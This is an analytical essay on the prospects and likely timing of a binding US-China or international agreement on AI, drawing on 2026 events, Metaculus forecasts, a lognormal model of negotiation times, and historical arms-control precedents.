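The United States and China have come closest to a shared rule on military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Trump and Xi apparently widened this principle at their meeting in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

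Taken literally, that would rule out many autonomous weapons. Yet the United States opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on those weapons at the Geneva conference, which ended within hours of Bessent's remarks. The two positions are compatible if Washington regards the understanding as a statement of good practice that it can interpret for itself.

The understanding is vague even as a statement of practice. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that a commander switches on a system that then attacks hundreds. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Nothing reported so far suggests that it legally binds either country, though Faisal calls it a deal that "binds only two countries".

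The understanding also does not cover frontier models or AI research. In September the two governments were only beginning to arrange a dialogue on AI safety. Their rivalry continued, and Udinmwen notes that Washington was tightening its ban on Chinese companies while the two leaders were agreeing on military AI.

### The shocks of 2026

Four events this year could have served as the kind of crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House think a binding agreement needs.

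The deadliest was an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war that began on 28 February. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, to help choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) cites American officials who blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

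In September, speakers and campaigners cited such strikes when they called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the Geneva conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Nobody has shown that a machine chose the school as a target without human approval, so a ban on autonomous weapons might not have covered that strike.

In April, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its skill at hacking. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to leading models, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats these steps as de facto licensing. They show that a worried government can act within months, although this one acted alone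 and used powers it already had.

In October, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Developers rushed out fixes, and the BBC and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that word of the flaws had leaked early. No mass attack had been reported by 26 October. The harm was limited, and the immediate fix was a software update that did not require a treaty.

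The most recent shock came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and withheld the methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat, but both brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards. It is too early to know whether governments will do more than speed up the same move.

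The last three events are discouraging when judged by the earlier test of a shared danger, which is whether having more of the weapon would have protected the victim. A government afraid of AI hacking has good reason to want a stronger model of its own, which can find the flaws in its systems before an attacker does. The cryptography case is partly different, because a weakness in a common standard exposes both the United States and China. But the obvious response is to replace the standard, which each can do without the other's consent.

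No binding limit has followed these events, but that is weak evidence that such shocks do not lead to limits. Even the 1963 test ban, the fastest limit in the earlier table, came nine months after its crisis, with talks already under way. The war in which the Minab strike took place began just over nine months ago. The major powers had no draft treaty on frontier models or AI research to take up when the shocks came.

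## Forecasts of when a binding AI agreement could come

Few people have tried to forecast the date of a binding AI agreement. The most detailed attempt is Guest's 2023 study. Users of Metaculus, an online platform that pools people's predictions, have since put probabilities on several versions of the question. The historical lags give a third estimate.

### The risk awareness moment

Guest considered one agreement, in which the United States and China would regulate the training of AI models to prevent a catastrophe from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Guest thought it at least 40 percent likely that such an agreement would start out less formal than a treaty. The forecast therefore includes some outcomes that would not be binding in the sense used here.

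The forecast starts from a "risk awareness moment", the time when concern about extreme AI risks becomes strong enough that extreme measures are possible, though not inevitable. Guest preferred this idea to a "warning shot" because concern can build gradually, without any accident. Policy elites, and probably also the general public, have to become concerned in at least one of the two countries. One country might be enough, because a frightened government can offer the other something in return. Guest expected the two countries' moments to come close together anyway, and was about 70 percent confident that Chinese elites would follow American ones within a year.

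If both countries reach that point and campaigners push hard for an agreement, Guest puts the chance of serious talks at about 40 percent. That figure combines a 60 percent chance that the United States and its allies first agree informally on what to propose to China with a 70 percent chance that talks with China follow. Both numbers are intuitions, because Guest found no good enough data on how often proposed agreements come about. Guest estimates that any agreement would be signed about four years after the risk awareness moment, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. This is slightly less than the 4.5-year average of Guest's past cases, mainly because Guest expects frightened leaders to negotiate faster.

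A follow-up report on whether four years would be soon enough gave at least a 40 percent chance that there would be time to put the agreement in place before it stopped being useful. That figure covers only the timing, not whether an agreement is reached. If it is independent of Guest's 40 percent chance of serious talks, the chance of an agreement that comes in time is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. The report relied on a review of forecasts whose median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2045, much later than many forecasters now expect.

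The follow-up report also gave a 60 percent chance that the moment would arrive by 2026. Whether it has is debatable, but Guest's countdown has probably not started in Washington, where leaders are worried enough to talk but extreme measures do not yet seem possible. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that new models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent had warned of AI attacks on American banks. Trump and Xi now discuss AI risks when they meet. But in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

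### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus asks separately whether the United States and China will sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, and whether both will be party to one. The first set of signing forecasts below is from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, and the values for both questions nine months later are from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*. In June 2026, Metaculus also listed a newer question about an agreement to limit frontier AI development.

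| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Before 2029 | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | – | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both sign a treaty | October 2025 | 26 | – | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2025 | 22 | – | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both agree to limit frontier AI | June 2026 | 144 | 9% | – | – | – |

The party forecast is lower because states must also ratify, which in the United States normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Delay explains only part of the gap. In Bennett's ten treaties, the median time from signature to entry into force was about 1.6 years. With that delay alone, the party forecast for 2035 should roughly match the signing forecast for mid-2033, which is about 36 percent if the chance rises evenly between 2030 and 2035, but it was 25 percent. Forecasters may expect some signed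 treaties to fail in the Senate, as the comprehensive test ban did in 1999, or the two small groups of forecasters may have disagreed.

With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones can shift the result. The signing forecasts fell by 9 to 21 points during 2025 as the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26, so the drop may partly reflect who was answering. But the party forecast for 2030 also fell, from 19 percent in July to 16 percent in October, according to Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024).

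The June 2026 forecast deserves more weight because it is newer and has far more forecasters. A 9 percent chance over about two and a half years is roughly 4 percent a year. At that rate, the chance by 2030 would be about 12 percent, less than half the 26 percent for signing a treaty. The different wording probably explains part of the gap. A treaty that only monitors AI would count for the signing question, and it would require less of both governments than an agreement to limit development.

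The historical lags suggest a similar range. Of the 18 weapons and activities in the larger of the earlier estimates, 16 had no binding limit four years after fielding, the point frontier models have reached if counted from 2022. Three of those 16 (19 percent) came under a first limit by year ten, which is 2032 for frontier models, and nine (56 percent) by year 25, which is 2047. Adding the seven kinds of small arms that no treaty limits lowers the shares to 13 and 39 percent. These figures include weak limits, and weapons are a poor analogy for frontier models. Still, 10 to 20 percent is a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a first binding limit by the early 2030s, and the newest Metaculus forecast is compatible with it.

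### Working out Guest's probabilities

Guest imagined a roughly lognormal curve for the time to signature, which has a longer tail on the slow side than on the fast side. In such a curve, the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution. The median is √(2 × 8) = 4 years, and the spread is:

σ = ln(8 ÷ 2) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.42

The share of successful talks that reach signature within t years is then:

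F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 4) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For three years, the expression in brackets is −0.29 ÷ 0.42, or about −0.68, and F is 25 percent. For five years, F is 70 percent. Each result has to be multiplied by the 40 percent chance that serious talks happen.

That multiplication assumes that serious talks always succeed eventually. About a fifth of the arms control talks in Nelson's data failed, so the last column also includes a factor of 0.81.

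| Years after the risk awareness moment | Signed by then, if talks succeed | Overall chance | Overall chance if a fifth of talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 70% | 28% | 23% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% | 31% |

The first row is too confident. Guest gave a 5 percent chance of signature within two years, and the near-zero chance within one year comes only from the assumed shape of the curve. The superpowers signed the limited test ban nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, although they had been negotiating for years before the crisis.

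Even if the moment arrived today, Guest's numbers would imply only about a 2 percent chance of signature before 2029. The Metaculus forecast is 9 percent, which is surprising because it does not assume any such moment. The Metaculus question may cover weaker agreements than the one Guest had in mind, or Guest's curve may assign too low a probability to a quick deal between two leaders who already meet several times a year.

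### Set against AI timelines

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The update's forecasters all now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a good deal. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

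Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047. The panel considered a different milestone from the forecast above and answered before the mathematical and research results of the autumn, but its dates are still about 20 years later.

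If the risk awareness moment came at the start of 2027, the chance of a signed agreement would be almost zero by the end of that year, 2 percent by the end of 2028 and 28 percent by the end of 2031. On the AI Futures Project's timeline, talks of ordinary length would finish after the milestone in nearly every case. The slower timeline leaves time for several rounds of talks, so the chance of an agreement depends almost entirely on whether governments start them. The speed of diplomacy therefore matters most if powerful AI is expected in 2027, while persuading both governments to negotiate matters more if it is expected in 2047.

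Neither date is a strict deadline, because an agreement could still be useful after AI takes over most research. The forecasts also depend on what governments do. The AI Futures Project's date assumes no substantial slowdown, but the two governments could informally agree to pause while they negotiate a binding text. The nuclear powers similarly paused testing in 1958, though the pause ended before they had a treaty.

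### Windows for four kinds of agreement

Different kinds of AI agreement could come at very different times, so a single date would be misleading. Each window below is an assumed start date plus the time that comparable past agreements took. The windows show when an agreement would be signed, if one is signed at all.

| Kind of agreement | Closest past cases | Time they took | Assumed start | Window |
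|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow preventive ban | Hostile weather, blinding lasers, weapons in space | 2 years from shared drafts; 9 to 10 from first proposal | Shared draft in 2027, or the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | 2029–2034 |
| US–China limit | Missile freeze of 1972, INF Treaty, START | 3 to 9 years of talks | Talks open in 2027 | 2030–2036 |
| Treaty without the main powers | Mines, cluster munitions | 1 to 2 years | A separate process in 2027, or after the Geneva mandate ends in 2028 | 2028–2030 |
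| Broad verified regime | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention | 3 to 12 years of talks, then years more for inspections | Talks open in 2028 | 2031–2040, with inspections working from about 2040 |

The starting dates are the weakest part of the table, because governments have usually taken much longer to open talks than to finish them. If talks on a US–China limit open in 2032 instead of 2027, the forecast window for that limit moves to 2035–2041.

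**A narrow preventive ban.** Such a ban would most likely cover a use of AI that neither the US nor China wants, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi both rejected that in 2024, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that their statement was not a formal agreement. The understanding between Trump and Xi in November may be a second candidate, though its scope is unclear. Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower. It would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had ordered the operation, so both armies could accept it without giving up much.

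A ban on autonomous weapons might still count as preventive under a strict definition. In October 2025, 17 Metaculus forecasters expected a G20 country to field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop in about April 2031. By the looser definition used earlier, such weapons have existed for 36 years. A ban on AI that does AI research without supervision would be preventive under either definition. But it differs from the ban on blinding lasers because companies value such research highly and use more of it every month, so it would need the same kind of bargain as a US–China limit.

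Something short of a major disaster may be enough to bring a narrow ban forward. The sale of two weapons made governments take blinding lasers seriously. A false alarm from an AI warning system during an exercise could have a similar effect if the American and Chinese governments both heard of it. The clearest sign that a ban was coming would be identical or joint drafts from the two countries, like those the United States and the Soviet Union submitted on hostile weather modification in 1975.

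**A US–China limit** would cap something both countries are building, perhaps the size of training runs or the number of chips in one place. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. They may be right, but in 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union also had good reason to avoid missiles with several warheads, and they could not agree on terms. Even when an agreement would benefit both sides, they still have to find terms that neither thinks the other can exploit.

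The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about limits on it. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they would also share methods for testing models at the dialogue planned for Shenzhen. Brookings recommends this kind of dialogue and stresses that it "is not a negotiation at all". The closest past case is the 1963 hotline agreement. The test ban followed within seven weeks, but talks on the ban had begun almost five years earlier.

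The United States could make China a serious offer by proposing to relax its chip controls in return for limits and inspection. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the best that China could buy, and that Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind". On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict access further, including through rented computers in other countries. But Bessent also said that few Chinese orders for the H200 had come in, as China tries to build its own supply, so the offer may lose value each year.

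A shock would bring these talks forward only if both governments saw a danger that they could not remove by building a better model. Losing control of a model would be such a danger, and criminals using a freely available model to attack banks in both countries might be another. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese models to have comparable hacking abilities soon and notes that a model built in either country can cause harm anywhere. But Bessent's response to AI-enabled cyberattacks resembled the American government's reaction to Sputnik. He argued that American companies must keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

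The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and may well announce more cooperation there, but another meeting would not mean that negotiations had begun. A stronger sign would be delegations with written authority to negotiate a limit, or a joint technical group asked to work out what to count. Even then, past agreements suggest that a signature would be at least three years away.

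**A treaty without the main powers** is the quickest of the four, and autonomous weapons are the obvious subject. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed in November for a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. More than 100 states wanted new law, and the Geneva convention has produced no new rules on weapons for 30 years. Six governments also co-sponsored a forum in New York in September where ministers asked for treaty talks, according to the Future of Life Institute. This support is as promising a base as Canada and Norway had.

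It is unclear whether these states will wait until 2028 for the expert group to finish. A massacre of civilians by weapons that clearly chose their own targets could persuade them to move negotiations outside the convention earlier, as the war in Lebanon did for cluster munitions. So could an open statement by the United States or Russia that it will never accept a binding text. An invitation from one government to a conference outside the convention, with a deadline and decisions by vote, would signal such a move.

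Such a treaty would probably not bind the armies that matter most. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031. The mine ban led many countries to destroy their stocks even without the major military powers, and a ban on autonomous weapons could restrain the dozens of smaller states that can add autonomy to their drones. For frontier models, a treaty without the major powers would achieve very little.

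Under **a broad verified regime**, many states would accept limits on AI development and let others check compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a particularly strict version, in which countries stop work towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Its main argument is that AI could take control from humans and that developers are not on track to solve that problem in time. It adds that a halt would reduce other dangers, including misuse and mass unemployment, so governments could support it even if they were not worried about AI taking control. The superpowers and West Germany likewise backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty for different reasons.

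The window is wide because governments could sign a treaty before or after they settle the inspection rules. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after three years of talks, and richer members then took an average of nine more years to bring inspection agreements into force. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, they first spent 9 to 12 years, by most counts, settling the inspection rules, and the treaty entered into force four years after signature. Either order leads to working inspections in about 2040. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Testing such methods before talks open could save negotiators several years.

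Few forecasts exist for a regime this strict. In March 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23 percent chance of an international moratorium with serious enforcement by the end of 2033. The market was very small, and its estimate looks high compared with the 9 percent chance that a much larger group gave any US–China agreement on limits before 2029, although the Manifold forecast covers five more years.

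Only a severe shock, with a clear cause and similar harm to all the major powers, seems likely to bring a broad regime forward by many years, and even that might not be enough. On Metaculus, 34 forecasters gave a 78 percent chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. An early sign of progress would be practical preparation for inspection, such as a register of large data centres or a trial visit by foreign inspectors. A new institution would also help. In Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, 86 forecasters gave a 35 percent chance in July 2026 that at least three G7 countries would take part in founding one before 2029. But an organisation without inspectors could exist for years before any limit followed.

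If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, all four of these windows open too late, and the earliest is for a treaty that the United States and China would probably not join. All four close before the median dates given by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

### Where diplomacy could be faster

AI could shorten talks by drafting and translating texts, comparing hundreds of versions of a clause, and searching for loopholes like those in the 1899 gas declaration. This work now takes diplomats and scientists months. If AI halved the time from the risk awareness moment to signature, Guest's median would fall from four years to two. The overall chance of signature would rise from 10 to 33 percent within three years, and from 28 to 39 percent within five. It could not exceed 40 percent, which is the chance that talks happen.

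Faster negotiation therefore matters most if powerful AI is only a few years away, but it doesn't help if governments refuse to open talks. Better drafts will not settle the dispute in Geneva over whether rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

AI might break the pattern more decisively in verification. Disputes over inspection held up many past talks. Of the measures Guest reviewed, developing and testing ways to monitor computing power ranked among the most valuable to take in advance. The follow-up report's guess was that inspections would take 6 to 12 months to start after an agreement, but perhaps only 1 to 3 if companies had already begun monitoring voluntarily. AI systems could help design monitoring methods and look for ways to cheat them, but they could also undermine them. Records from a chip are only as trustworthy as the cryptography that protects them, and AI models have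 just found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

### Where diffusion could be faster

The effect of faster diffusion depends on who is catching up. In June, 49 Metaculus forecasters expected the American lead in AI at the start of 2027 to be only about two months on each of three measures. Four years of talks would last 24 times as long. Such a short lead could help the US and China agree on a limit, as rough equality helped the missile freeze of 1972, because a government that cannot hope to keep a lead gives up less by agreeing to a cap.

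The spread of AI beyond the United States and China makes a limit harder to achieve. Metaculus forecasters expected the United States alone to hold about 63 percent of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2028, so a deal between the two countries would initially cover most of it. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Suppose it falls by two-thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. A model that costs $1 billion to train when talks open would cost about $12 million when they finish four years later, which many companies and almost any government could afford. By then, the limit would need to cover dozens of countries.

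The INF Treaty had a slower version of this problem as missiles spread to countries outside it. AI could spread to other countries while the talks are still under way. A US–China limit would probably need a rule from the start for adding members, and a cap that tightens as training becomes cheaper. A ban on a particular use is less vulnerable to this spread because it can work even when every army has the technology, as the ban on gas mostly did in the Second World War.
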